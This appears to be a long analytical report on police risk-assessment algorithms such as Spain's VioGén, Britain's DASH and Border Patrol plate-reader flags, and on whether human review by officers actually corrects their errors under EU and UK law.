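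The software gives each answer a weight and adds up the weights. In an earlier version that Eticas examined, up to about 9.4 points meant no appreciable risk, up to 21.9 low, up to 34.7 medium, up to 45.3 high, and anything above that extreme. A woman with 21 points would have been graded low and a woman with 22 medium, even though they could have given almost the same answers.

The designers built that version using the cases of 3,907 women from autumn 2015, whom they followed until the next April to see who suffered further violence. They set the lowest cut-off so that few women in danger would fall below it, and they wanted most grave cases to be graded medium or above. They also wanted the number of women in each grade to match the resources police had to protect them. A low grade therefore partly reflects how many officers Spain has, which is easy to forget when reading it.

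### What each grade brings

Police must take set measures for each grade. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that police patrol near the homes of women with higher grades and monitor the man, and that an extreme grade brings 24-hour surveillance. Women with low grades mostly get follow-up calls. The Spanish Interior Ministry's current rules, *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), also set deadlines for reassessing each woman.

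| Grade | Active cases, May 2026 | Share | Police must reassess within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 87,005 | 84.5% | 60 days if court measures are in force, otherwise 90 |
| Medium | 14,736 | 14.3% | 30 days |
| High | 1,168 | 1.1% | 7 days |
| Extreme | 28 | 0.03% | 72 hours |

VioGén also checks for combinations of answers that suggest the man might kill the woman. If it finds one and her grade is medium or above, it sends the judge a note recommending an expert assessment. A woman wrongly graded low can therefore lose this warning as well as get fewer patrols.

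Judges also see the grade. In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman told police near Seville that her husband had punched and choked her. After an interview of about five hours, VioGén graded her risk as negligible. The next day a judge, who could have corrected the police assessment, refused her a restraining order, citing the grade and the husband's lack of a criminal record. About a month later her husband killed her. In 2020 her family won a case against the state for failing to assess the danger properly.

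### The grades that officers leave unchanged

An officer can raise VioGén's grade because of signs that the questionnaire does not cover, but cannot lower it. Spanish officials told the New York Times that police accept the grade about 95 per cent of the time. Eticas gives the same figure from a 2014 thesis, so it may be old. The figure is a share of grades, although Eticas at one point calls it a share of officers, so it does not show whether a few officers make most of the changes.

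The figure also cannot show how many officers accepted a grade without judging it. Some will have thought about the case and agreed with the grade. Others may have thought the grade too high, but the rules did not let them lower it, so their cases count as acceptances too.

Officers also use their judgement earlier, when they answer the questions. They have to decide whether a man's jealousy was extreme, and whether a shove counts as serious violence. The ministry's rules tell them to check the woman's account with witnesses, relatives and documents, and to leave as few answers as possible at "not known". They can fill in the form again until they send the case to the court, within 72 hours. An officer who wanted a lower grade could probably get one by answering differently, and the record would still show that the officer had left the grade unchanged. Studies in Britain and Canada found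 probation officers choosing answers to get the score they already thought was right.

Lobna Hemid's case shows what an officer might notice that the VioGén grade leaves out. In January 2022 her husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack in their flat outside Madrid. A police report noted that she was tired during questioning and wanted to go home. Neighbours had heard her screams but told the New York Times that police did not interview them. VioGén graded her risk as low, and the police accepted the grade. Her husband left custody the next day, largely ignored a restraining order, and killed her seven weeks after the beating.

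The software had no way to detect that the woman answering was exhausted or that nobody had asked the neighbours. The officer in the room knew both facts, and both were reasons to distrust the grade, however many points she scored. Another woman, Luz, told the newspaper that she had repeatedly received low grades because she was ashamed and afraid to tell everything to village officers, some of whom she knew. After a specialist lawyer helped her, her grade rose to extreme.

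### Deaths after low grades

Partners or former partners killed 990 women in Spain between 2007 and the 2024 investigation. Police had assessed 247 of these women with VioGén, but the ministry would not disclose their grades. The New York Times found grades for 98 women in reports by a judicial agency, and 55 of those grades were negligible or low.

It is alarming that 55 of the 98 women had one of the two lowest grades, but more of them would have if the grades had nothing to do with danger. In 2024 about 83 per cent of active cases had one of those grades, and the same share of the 98 women would be about 81. The comparison is rough, because the deaths go back years and the women with higher grades got more protection. It suggests that VioGén picks out some of the women in most danger but misses many others.

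The ministry replied that homicide is hard to predict because it is so rare, that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and that in others the killer was a different partner. It said about 0.03 per cent of assessed women were later killed. It also said it was an "incontestable fact" that VioGén had reduced violence, and that repeat attacks had fallen from 40 to 15 per cent of cases since 2007.

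The point about rarity is fair. The claim about repeat attacks is weaker, because Spain was also changing its laws and services for these women over the same period, and there was no comparison group without VioGén. Juanjo Medina, a University of Seville researcher who has studied the system, said its effectiveness remained unclear. The ministry could help settle this by publishing the grades and outcomes, or by letting outsiders test the system. Eticas says the ministry did not take up its offer of a free, confidential audit.

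### The 2025 revision

The ministry signed new rules in January 2025. They came into force on 1 July, according to *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy, 2025), which dates the new software, VioGén 2, to October 2024. The rules abolish the grade "no appreciable risk". The ministry says the name was inaccurate because some women given that grade later suffered serious attacks.

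The bottom grade is now "low", which the rules define as roughly the risk that an average woman among known victims faces. That is quite different from a small risk, but an officer, a judge or the woman herself could easily take "low" in its everyday sense and conclude that she is fairly safe.

The change mostly affected the label. In May 2026 the lowest grade alone covered 84.5 per cent of active cases, close to the 87 per cent that the two lowest grades together covered in 2021.

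Police must also tell the woman her grade and the main reasons for it. This rule may matter more, because a woman who hears that she is low risk, and why, can point out what the officer missed. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reports that only 35 per cent of the women interviewed for the earlier audit knew their grade.

Madrid's regional government said that three of the last four women killed there since October 2025 had been graded low, and asked for a thorough review of the questionnaire. About 88 per cent of Madrid's active cases are graded low, so three out of four is close to what one would expect if the grades had no predictive value, but four deaths are far too few to show that they have none.

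### When officers do the grading themselves

British police have long used a checklist called DASH, which stands for domestic abuse, stalking and honour-based violence. The officer asks the questions and then decides whether the risk is standard, medium or high. No software suggests a risk level, so the officer has no default to accept.

Officers using DASH choose the grade themselves. Turner, Medina and Brown (2019), in *Dashing Hopes?*, studied records from a large British force and found that these grades were poor at identifying who would suffer or commit further abuse, which suggests that computed grades are not the main problem. The answers to the form's questions were also weak predictors, even when a statistical model combined them. Part of the problem was therefore what the form asked or how officers filled it in, which a better final judgement could not have fixed.

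The College of Policing has developed and piloted a different questionnaire, DARA, for the first officers on the scene. In 2025 the British safeguarding minister, Jess Phillips, acknowledged that DASH had problems and said the government was reviewing the system around it.

Removing the computer therefore doesn't guarantee better grades. DASH lets officers decide for themselves but gives them little help in making a good decision.

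### An English force where officers checked the scores

Officers can also have a computed score and the means to question it. For *Algorithmic policing*, Marciniak (2022) interviewed seven people in a mid-sized English force in 2018. The force's software gave a regularly updated score to every suspect and convicted offender in its database. The score was the person's estimated risk of reoffending multiplied by a measure of harm, which was the sum of values assigned to their past offences. A murder counted for 100, for example, and a burglary for 40, so three burglaries counted for more than a murder.

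Officers could open the case files behind a score in the same program. A chief inspector described a woman who had appeared on the most-wanted list after police arrested her and more than 20 other people in a murder inquiry. Police had not charged her. The score was supposed to count only convictions and cases still before the courts, but the arrest had raised hers. Officers looked at the file and took her off the list.

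In another case, the score correctly identified a risk that officers had missed. A neighbour had reported a threat between two brothers, and the officers who attended had not treated it as especially serious. The software gave the incident a high score, and someone who looked into why found that the young man who had made the threat had a history that made a stabbing plausible. The force then put stronger safeguards in place.

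The scores affected whom these officers thought about, even though the officers did not accept them blindly. An officer would filter the list by area or type of offence and begin with the names at the top. In meetings about where to send staff, anyone who decided to ignore a high score had to justify it. One detective described a woman who received threats through the post and was then stabbed. The software had given little warning because it had no earlier record to work from. An officer who spends the morning on the names at the top of the list has less time for a case like hers.

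Some officers used the scores to find people who might accept help with housing or drug problems, while others used them to decide whom to arrest first. The manager who coordinated the software said a person wanted for shoplifting might become a priority because he was "a really nasty individual". Budget cuts had left less help to offer, and Marciniak warns that arrest could become the usual response.

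His interviewees were among the software's keenest users, and several had given feedback to its developers. Their colleagues may have checked the files less often. He also relied on what officers told him and did not watch them make decisions.

### Why accepting is the easy choice

Officers may sometimes accept a grade because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. But an officer without that bias would still have practical reasons not to change a grade.

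One reason officers accept the computed grade is lack of time. A commander in Seville told the New York Times that about 20 new cases arrived every day. A police union said that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims. According to Eticas, a 2020 study found that officers relied on the computed grade more when the pandemic increased their workload.

Officers also start with a grade from the questionnaire. They have nothing more to decide unless they disagree with it, in which case they have to find grounds outside the questionnaire. Raising the grade creates work for colleagues, because the measures for the higher grade are compulsory. If the unit can't provide them, the officer must report this to a superior and record it.

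Officers also rarely find out that they were wrong. Roughly 15 women a year are killed after being assessed with VioGén, out of tens of thousands of active cases. At that rate, an officer with 100 cases would see one of the women killed about once in 50 years. Repeat attacks are much more common, and 14 per cent of women with a low grade reported further harm, according to the ministry's figures. But a different officer may take the next report, so the first may never hear of it.

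Following a score also gives officers an answer if they are blamed later. The English chief inspector feared that one day something terrible would happen after a high score and someone would ask, "It was there. Why didn't you do it?"

The table below uses invented numbers to illustrate how these pressures combine. The numbers are hours of work for the officer, including time spent answering questions if a serious attack follows. The first two rows describe an officer who thinks a low grade is too low, and the last two describe one who thinks a high grade is too high, in a system that allows officers to lower grades.

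| Choice | Extra work now | Chance of a serious attack | Hours of questions if it happens | Expected cost to the officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept "low" | 0 hours | 4% | 50 | 2 hours |
| Raise to "medium" | 3 hours | 2% | 50 | 4 hours |
| Accept "high" | 0 hours | 1% | 50 | 0.5 hours |
| Lower to "medium" | 1 hour | 1% | 400 | 5 hours |

In this example, raising the grade halves the woman's danger but doubles the trouble the officer can expect. In the other case, an attack is equally likely whatever the officer does, so lowering the grade would free patrols for someone else without harming this woman. The officer still has a strong reason not to lower it, because questions after an attack would be far harder to answer with a signed override in the file.

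A force could change these sums by requiring officers to write reasons for accepting a grade as well as for raising it. Suppose officers spend two of the three hours for raising a grade writing reasons. If accepting it also required two hours of writing, both choices would total four hours. In practice, a requirement like that would probably produce many stock sentences, as it did in the Los Angeles database of chronic offenders.

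In practice, who gets blamed is less clear than in the table. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences human decisions, says that people credit the system when it succeeds and blame a human for monitoring it poorly when it fails. If she is right, accepting a grade may protect officers from blame less than they expect.

### The case for a strong default

A default score that officers rarely change may still be better for victims than what came before. Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who helped develop VioGén, says that investigations used to depend on the individual officer's experience. If a woman comes to the station late at night and meets a young officer who has never handled such a case, the questionnaire at least makes sure the officer asks about weapons, threats and jealousy. It also helps when an experienced officer thinks the woman is exaggerating.

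The ban on lowering grades is especially useful against that second officer. It makes the computed grade a minimum, so a dismissive officer cannot reduce her protection at the last step, though a conscientious one can still add to it. The weak results for DASH support this argument, since they give little reason to think most officers would do better with more freedom.

However, the minimum depends on the answers, and the dismissive officer is also the one who asks the questions and decides what counts as a threat. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that few Spanish police had training in this kind of violence and that some relied blindly on the result. Some victims' groups object to any low grade, because going to the police can itself provoke the man. Several want psychologists or other specialists to lead the interviews, which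 would improve the answers the software uses.

The defence also depends on whom a false alarm harms. If VioGén overestimates the danger, the woman gets more calls and patrols than she needs. This takes police time and puts the man under more surveillance, but for her it is usually better than underestimating the danger. When software wrongly marks someone as a possible offender, it harms that person. Participants in the 2026 workshop run by Jorgensen and colleagues made a similar distinction. All four groups that assessed predictions of offending called them unacceptable, while three of five groups would have allowed predictions of who might become a victim, with rigorous checks.

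### Traffic stops that begin with a flag

American drivers have experienced the other kind of false alarm. In November 2025 an Associated Press investigation described how US Border Patrol uses licence-plate cameras to pick out suspicious journeys. PBS's *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with suspicious travel patterns* reports that the agency set its own criteria, and that people had been stopped for things many innocent people do, such as using back roads, driving a rental car or making a short trip to the border region.

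Border Patrol flagged an overnight work trip that Alek Schott, who lives in the Houston area, made to Carrizo Springs in southern Texas. A sheriff's deputy near San Antonio then pulled him over for supposedly drifting out of his lane. Dashcam footage later showed that he had not drifted, according to Reason's *Mass Surveillance Is Powering a New Era of Pretextual Traffic Stops* (2025). The deputy questioned him for ten minutes and called for a drug dog, and officers said the dog reacted. They kept him at the roadside for more than an hour and searched his truck but found nothing, and Schott is suing. According to the San Antonio Observer, court records show that the deputies exchanged details about drivers with federal agents in a group chat.

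Police in Kingsville, Texas, stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo at Border Patrol's request. The Daily Beast's *Trump Hatches Creepy New Plot to Target Suspicious Drivers* reports that the officers found only cash from customers of the delivery business he worked for. They arrested him on suspicion of money laundering, but the case later collapsed. His employer said it had spent $20,000 clearing his name.

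An officer's independent suspicion is whatever remains without the flag. In Schott's case, that was a traffic offence that the footage disproved, and then the dog. In other stops the officer may have seen a real offence. Common Dreams lists minor speeding, tinted windows and an air freshener in the windscreen. American law generally lets police stop a driver for a genuine traffic offence even if they have another motive. But tinted windows are hardly evidence of smuggling, so they give the officer a legal ground for the stop without making the software's guess more likely to be right.

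Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, describes an immigration officer who testified that a raid had followed a lead from software called ELITE. The officer did not know what data the recommendation came from. Laperruque also cites a case from September 2025 in which an officer who claimed to be from the FBI stopped a woman on a long road trip and said her driving pattern had been flagged as suspicious.

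The practice extends beyond Border Patrol. Stanley (2025), in *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police*, reports that Flock, which runs a nationwide network of plate readers, had begun offering to alert police to suspicious patterns of movement. Dan Goldman, a Democratic congressman, objected to the Border Patrol programme, saying "Driving isn't probable cause", according to OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025).

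The known cases are mostly ones that went wrong, so they don't show how often flagged drivers were carrying drugs or smuggling people. Outsiders can't work this out because Border Patrol has tried to keep the programme out of court documents and police reports. Former officials told the Associated Press that it had even proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing details. The secrecy also hides mistakes from the police. If a deputy searches a flagged truck and finds nothing, but the report mentions only that the truck drifted out of its lane, nobody can count the stop as a false alarm.

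## Whether human review corrects the computer's mistakes

A human reviewer corrects a computer's mistakes only by overriding it in the right cases. Suppose that software sorts cases into dangerous and not dangerous, and that an officer can reverse its answer. Let e be the share of cases the software gets wrong, r the share of all cases in which officers override it, and q the share of those overrides that are right. Every right override removes an error and every wrong one adds an error, so the share of wrong decisions after review is

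e − rq + r(1 − q) = e + r(1 − 2q)

Suppose the software gets 200 of 1,000 cases wrong. Officers override it in 50 cases, and 30 of those overrides are right. The officers fix 30 errors and make 20 new ones, which leaves 190 errors. Their review cuts the error rate from 20 per cent to 19 per cent.

Review reduces errors only if more than half of officers' overrides are correct. If the software is wrong in 20 per cent of cases, officers who override 5 per cent of cases at random will be right one time in five, and the error rate will rise to 23 per cent. To reduce errors, they have to find mistakes at more than two and a half times the rate expected by chance. If the software is wrong in only 2 per cent of cases, they have to find mistakes at more than 25 times the rate expected by chance.

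Officers can also override the software too often. If they override it more than twice as often as it errs, most of their overrides must be wrong, because they cannot fix more errors than it makes. For example, if the software makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases and officers override it 50 times, they would create 30 new errors even if they caught all 20.

The agreement rate, the share of cases in which officers leave the software's output alone, is by itself little evidence of whether they correct its mistakes. If the software is wrong in 20 per cent of cases and officers agree with it 95 per cent of the time, the final error rate could be anywhere from 15 per cent, if every change corrects a mistake, to 25 per cent, if every change introduces one. Spanish police accept VioGén's grade about 95 per cent of the time, but this rate doesn't show whether their changes are improvements.

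Green (2022) reports in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that European and British data protection guidance warns reviewers against agreeing with an algorithm too often, because the decision may then count as fully automated. Near-total agreement can mean that nobody is reading the cases. But if a police force responded by expecting a certain number of overrides, officers would have a reason to reverse correct answers.

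The threshold of one half is right only if both kinds of error are equally bad. If leaving a woman in danger with a low grade is ten times as bad as protecting a woman who does not need it, raising a grade is worthwhile when it is right more than one time in eleven. An officer who raises many grades unnecessarily could still be doing the right thing, as long as the extra protection is not taken from someone who needs it more.

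When a tool uses three or more risk grades, an officer who spots a wrong grade can still replace it with another wrong one.

A force can count r from its own records, but q is much harder to measure. If an officer raises a grade, police protect the woman and nobody attacks her, then the force cannot tell from its records whether the protection worked or she was never in danger.

### Advice that officers already agree with

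Officers who override the software whenever they disagree with it make the same decisions, and therefore the same errors, as they would have made without it. Selective adherence, the tendency to follow only advice one already agrees with, pushes officers toward this pattern.

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *'Just like I thought'*, looked for the habit in 124 Dutch police officers. In spring 2021 each officer read up to three short scenarios, about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. A mock system, modelled on one the Dutch police were developing, predicted the offenders' escape routes and recommended one of two places from which to close off the area. The officer then chose between the two.

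Other officers had told the researchers beforehand that cash-machine robbers nearly always flee in fast cars along a motorway, so only one of the two places in that scenario was near the motorway. The system recommended this expected place to some participants, chosen at random, and the unexpected place to the others. Some participants also saw a one-sentence reason, for example that robbery suspects often flee via the motorway. The table shows how much participants trusted the recommendation, on a scale from 1 to 7.

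| Recommended place | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The one officers would expect | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| The other one | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted the expected recommendation more, by about 0.4 points after statistical adjustment, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The explanations had no statistically significant effect. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it. The odds rose by about 28 per cent for each point of trust, but this link only just reached statistical significance.

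Officers in the study by Selten and colleagues trusted a recommendation less when it named a place they didn't expect, but they didn't reject it. Their average trust was still well above 4, the middle of the scale. This effect is milder than the paper's conclusion that officers trust only recommendations that confirm what they already thought.

Discounting surprising advice is sensible if the officer's experience is reliable. The experiment could not test whether it was, because neither place was the right answer, so it gives no value for q. The researchers also excluded from their analysis a group of participants who saw no recommendation. Comparing the other participants with that group might have shown how many officers changed their minds because of the software.

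Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, had already run related experiments in the Netherlands on decisions about schoolteachers. In the first, 605 people saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. The researchers told some of them that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. People followed the algorithm's prediction no more than the expert's, so the researchers found no automation bias. But this comparison would not show whether people trusted both too much.

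Their second experiment, with 904 people, varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and again it made no difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. This pattern did not appear when the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants. They suggest that a recent Dutch scandal over childcare benefits, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, had made officials more alert to such bias.

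The police experiment concerned useful knowledge about how robbers usually escape, while the teacher experiments concerned stereotypes about a teacher's ethnicity. An officer on patrol who feels that the software is wrong may find it hard to tell whether that feeling comes from knowledge or from a stereotype.

### Advice about which officers have no opinion

Officers appear to defer more to the computer when they have no expectation of their own. Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London, where police judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they were. In Detroit, police arrested a man based solely on a clearly wrong match, the first known case of its kind in the United States.

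Officers know something about getaway routes, but they usually have no prior view on whether a stranger in a blurred picture is a particular man in a database. That difference may explain why automation bias appeared in London but not in the Dutch experiment. Risk scores for people fall somewhere in between, because an officer who has just interviewed a frightened woman can check her risk grade against the impression she gave, while one who sees an unfamiliar name at the top of a list has nothing to compare it with.

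Selten and colleagues point out that automation bias occurs mainly in fields that have long used highly reliable systems, such as aviation. So police who ignore a new tool might trust it too readily after it has been right for several years.

A risk score can also influence people who don't follow it. Green reviews studies in which judges, law students and lay people made simulated bail and sentencing decisions. Those who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk and less to everything else, apparently without noticing. Frequent disagreement with the computer's recommendations therefore doesn't show that people judged independently.

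### Whether explanations improve decisions

Police forces and software developers often hope that explaining the software's recommendations will help officers override the right ones. Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025), in *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, call this goal appropriate reliance, where officers neither stubbornly reject recommendations nor complacently accept them. An explanation that makes officers trust the software more will lead them to override it less often, but it will correct more mistakes only if it also helps them tell good output from bad.

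Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, tested this with 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 lay people recruited online. In each of eight rounds, participants read invented notes from a police diary and an intelligence unit, and chose a hotspot to patrol. They then saw an AI assistant's choice and made a final decision. Depending on their group, they saw no explanation of the AI's choice, a written one, a visual one or both. The explanations gave a confidence score, the share each factor contributed, a similar past case and the weather.

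The retired officers who saw both text and pictures reported the most trust, an average of 61 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the other groups. With 12 people divided among four groups, one person's high rating could account for much of that gap. Among the lay people, explanations did not significantly affect trust, although participants found the visual and combined versions more useful than no explanation. No kind of explanation in either study helped people to follow the assistant when it was right and reject it when it was wrong.

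The researchers arranged the eight rounds so that the assistant was right in four and the notes were right in five. On average, the retired officers chose correctly in four rounds and the lay people in three. Always copying the assistant would have matched the retired officers' score and beaten the lay people's, while always following the notes would have beaten both.

These participants had even made their own choice before they saw the assistant's, which Green lists among the more promising ways to improve human review. But the experiment may have been unfair to them. The researchers decided which hotspots were correct to cover different combinations of right and wrong, so the participants may have had no clue that a recommendation was bad. Real officers sometimes have such clues, but in many cases they don't.

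Twelve of the lay participants said that when an explanation was hard to follow, they accepted the assistant's recommendation because working out whether it was right took too much effort. Half of the retired officers wrote that they reasoned for themselves first and then looked at the recommendation.

In several other experiments that Green reviews, explanations made people trust an algorithm's recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong. In one, this happened even though the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. Another study in the review found that people who could see how a model worked were worse at noticing its mistakes.

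Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, found that explanations of any kind increased citizens' trust in recommendations from a digital police service. They suggest that people may be responding to the effort of explaining rather than to the content. If officers react in the same way, explaining a score could make them more confident in it without making them better at judging it.

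Neither police experiment tested an explanation that let officers check the underlying records. Officers in the English force Marciniak studied found the mistake in one woman's score by checking the records behind it. They would not have found it from a statement that her criminal history contributed 60 per cent of the score.

### How oversight rules can protect a bad tool

Green collected 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other official texts that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that a computer makes alone, another 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that most research shows people cannot oversee algorithms as these rules require. The rules therefore do harm, in Green's view, because they reassure the public about tools that should not be in use and shift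 the blame for mistakes to the people operating them.

In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending, when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is self-defeating. There is no reason to use a score that may not change any sentence, since it can improve sentencing only by changing some.

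After the Detroit arrest, the three companies behind the facial recognition system and the city's police chief all blamed the investigators, whom the force disciplined. The chief had himself said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the investigators were careless but holds the chief and the companies more responsible, because they chose to put such a tool into use. An officer who knew how often the system was wrong would also have had little reason to arrest anyone because of a match.

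The Dutch justice minister offered the same kind of reassurance when he told parliament that a human judgement always came before police action.

Individual reviewers also struggle to notice some kinds of mistake. Adensamer and Klausner (2021), in *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop*, distinguish the "retail bias" of one official from the "wholesale bias" of software that everyone uses. In their example, a biased caseworker who handles 12 cases a day affects about 3,000 people a year, while a system with the same bias in 30 offices affects up to 900,000. An officer who reviews a single grade cannot see that the software is overrating everybody from one housing estate, because that pattern is visible only when someone looks at thousands of grades together.

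Green's examples show officials using human oversight to defend a tool, but they don't show that the officials would have rejected the tool without it. Much of his evidence about bad overrides comes from American courts and from experiments with lay people, and experienced police officers may make different mistakes.

### Reviewers who caught errors and reviewers who added them

The best counterexample comes from child protection. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a computer score helps staff decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. Green acknowledges an evaluation showing that staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, cites a related finding that the score alone would have produced a larger gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases went forward. Staff narrowed the gap by considering each case as a whole and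 allowing for the tool's limits. They did this even though the county required written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides.

According to Pruss, the recommendations of a risk tool used in Virginia would have lengthened young people's sentences, but judges regularly departed from them and so avoided part of that harm. The judges also gave Black defendants harsher sentences than other defendants with the same risk score. A single figure for q would have hidden that their overrides helped one group and harmed another. In Kentucky, judges ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, which widened the racial gap in pretrial release.

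Elsewhere in Pennsylvania, review had no effect because judges overwhelmingly ignored a sentencing tool that the state introduced in 2020. Pruss found this by interviewing 23 judges and other officials. Some judges called the tool "useless" or "a waste of time". It gives each defendant between 0 and 18 points, but after years of public criticism the state's sentencing commission had stopped showing judges the score. For a defendant with a low or high score, judges saw only the words "Additional Information", a prompt to consider ordering a background report. For everyone else, they saw "NA".

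The commission's changes kept judges from relying too heavily on the score, but also left them with very little to use. The commission's own early analysis found no effect on sentencing. Pruss also attributes this to differences between counties in how often judges order background reports, and to poor communication with judges about the tool. Only 17 per cent of the judges she approached agreed to talk, and she thinks they probably knew more about such tools than most judges.

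So Green is right that requiring human review does not make it effective, but his claim that people are unable to oversee algorithms is too strong. The Allegheny staff probably did well because they had information from outside the score, including what the caller had just told them. Precobs analysts also used outside information when they rejected an alert because they knew the circumstances of a burglary. A patrol officer who is shown a coloured square with no explanation has no such advantage over the software.

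Green proposes that an agency should have to justify in writing why it needs an algorithm, with evidence that the people overseeing it will improve its decisions. The public should then be able to review and reject the plan before anyone uses the tool. He does not want to remove human reviewers, but he thinks that if officials would not trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, they should improve it or, if they cannot, stop using it.

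### What the law requires in the EU and the UK

The EU's Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, which predates the AI Act, restricts police decisions that a computer makes alone when they seriously affect someone. On a literal reading, an officer's signature can be enough to exempt a decision from such a rule. Green warns that this gives agencies an incentive to add a reviewer who approves everything.

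The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned the use of AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on profiling or on an assessment of personality. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. Because "solely" describes what the prediction is based on, a police force could not make a banned tool lawful just by having an officer sign off its scores.

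Other AI tools that assess a person's risk of offending or of becoming a victim count as high-risk. Their makers must design them so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it

Under the EU's AI Act, police forces must assign human oversight of high-risk systems to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It is not clear how the authority requirement would apply to a tool like VioGén, because officers may raise its risk grades but not lower them. However, a fixed questionnaire with weighted answers might not count as AI under the Act. The Act's list of high-risk police uses covers assessments of people rather than places, so these duties would not normally apply to an ordinary map of burglary risk.

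Under the Act as passed in 2024, most of the high-risk duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for tools of this kind, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A force planning to buy such a tool therefore needs the amended text of the Act, because many published guides still give the original date.

A separate part of the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 governs how police use personal data for law enforcement. It barred police from making a significant decision about someone by computer alone unless another law required or authorised it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrites this rule to treat a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether there was such involvement must consider how far the decision relied on profiling.

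The 2025 Act also makes it easier to fully automate some decisions. It keeps the tightest limits for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about race or health, and otherwise relies on safeguards. People must be able to learn about the decision, challenge it and have a human review it. Police can skip some of these steps if following them would, for example, obstruct an investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as practicable.

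A custody officer who reads a file, compares it with the score and then decides is clearly involved in a meaningful way. The law is less clear about an officer who glances at a grade and clicks "accept". The UK's data protection regulator has said, in guidance on the general rules, that a decision is still automated if a human only rubber-stamps it. But none of the policies Green studied includes a way to tell a rubber stamp from a real review, and an officer who agrees with the score leaves the same entry in the system however long they thought about it.

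These British rules probably do not cover patrol maps either, because sending a car to a street is not a decision about an identified person. If the officer then stops someone, the ordinary law on police stops applies, whatever the map showed.

### What a public register can tell an officer

The UK government has also tried to make algorithms easier to scrutinise by publishing descriptions of them. In November 2021 it launched the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for public bodies to fill in, with one part for a short description in plain language and another for technical details. Zilka, Ashurst and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Police Perspectives on Algorithmic Transparency*, interviewed 16 people about an early version in February and March 2022. Ten worked for police organisations and six for companies or as consultants.

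Most of the interviewees saw advantages in transparency. Forces could show the public that they had nothing to hide, and could learn from each other's failures, which was difficult when nobody knew what other forces were using. One police interviewee thought the form might prompt a force to imagine the worst a tool could do. The interviewees had volunteered to talk about transparency, so they may have liked the idea more than their colleagues would.

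Their worries were mostly practical. They could not tell which tools the standard covered, and one wondered when an Excel macro becomes something to be transparent about. Some expected suppliers to resist publishing trade secrets. A consultant feared that if a tool for predicting which crimes police can solve were published, criminals could exploit it by being careful about the few pieces of evidence it considers. Another interviewee asked whether the whole exercise might turn out to be more trouble than it was worth.

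Several interviewees worried that the public would misread accuracy figures. One police interviewee said that a precision of 60 per cent "doesn't sound very good at all" to someone with nothing to compare it with, though it would be extraordinarily good for a rare event such as a serious assault. The next version of the government's standard added a field for how well a tool performs and more guidance on what to write. Taking part remained voluntary, and few police tools appeared on the register.

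Even a complete register would not explain a score to the officer who has to act on it. An entry describes how a tool works in general, but the officer needs to know why it graded a particular woman's risk as medium. Selten and colleagues call these global and local explanations. A register might show that a domestic abuse tool takes earlier violence into account, but not that the tool had missed an assault recorded by another force, which would justify an override.

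The register could still publish each grade's track record, which would give officers a rough idea of e. To raise q, officers need to know which particular grades are wrong, and they can only tell if the relevant facts are on their screen.

Hardly any interviewees mentioned officers as readers of this information. One from the commercial side did, telling Zilka and colleagues that his team had wanted from the start to build a tool where "the cops that are using it will know why" it reaches its decisions. A developer has to plan for such explanations while designing the tool, because a government cannot add them later on a web page.

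## Designing the system with officers and the people it affects

The Dutch intelligence officers asked for the main reasons behind each coloured square when CAS was already in use, and did not get them. If someone had asked them what they needed before the data scientists built CAS, the display could have included those reasons. Collaborative design means involving the people who will use a tool and the people it will affect while the force can still change or reject the tool.

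Police forces seldom involve officers and affected communities in designing these systems. Jorgensen and colleagues write that managers and technical teams usually make decisions about AI, and that the communities most affected rarely take part. Sayer, Polajnar and Spence (2025), in *RUDI*, cite earlier research suggesting that forces and the people who build their models often work separately and may never meet.

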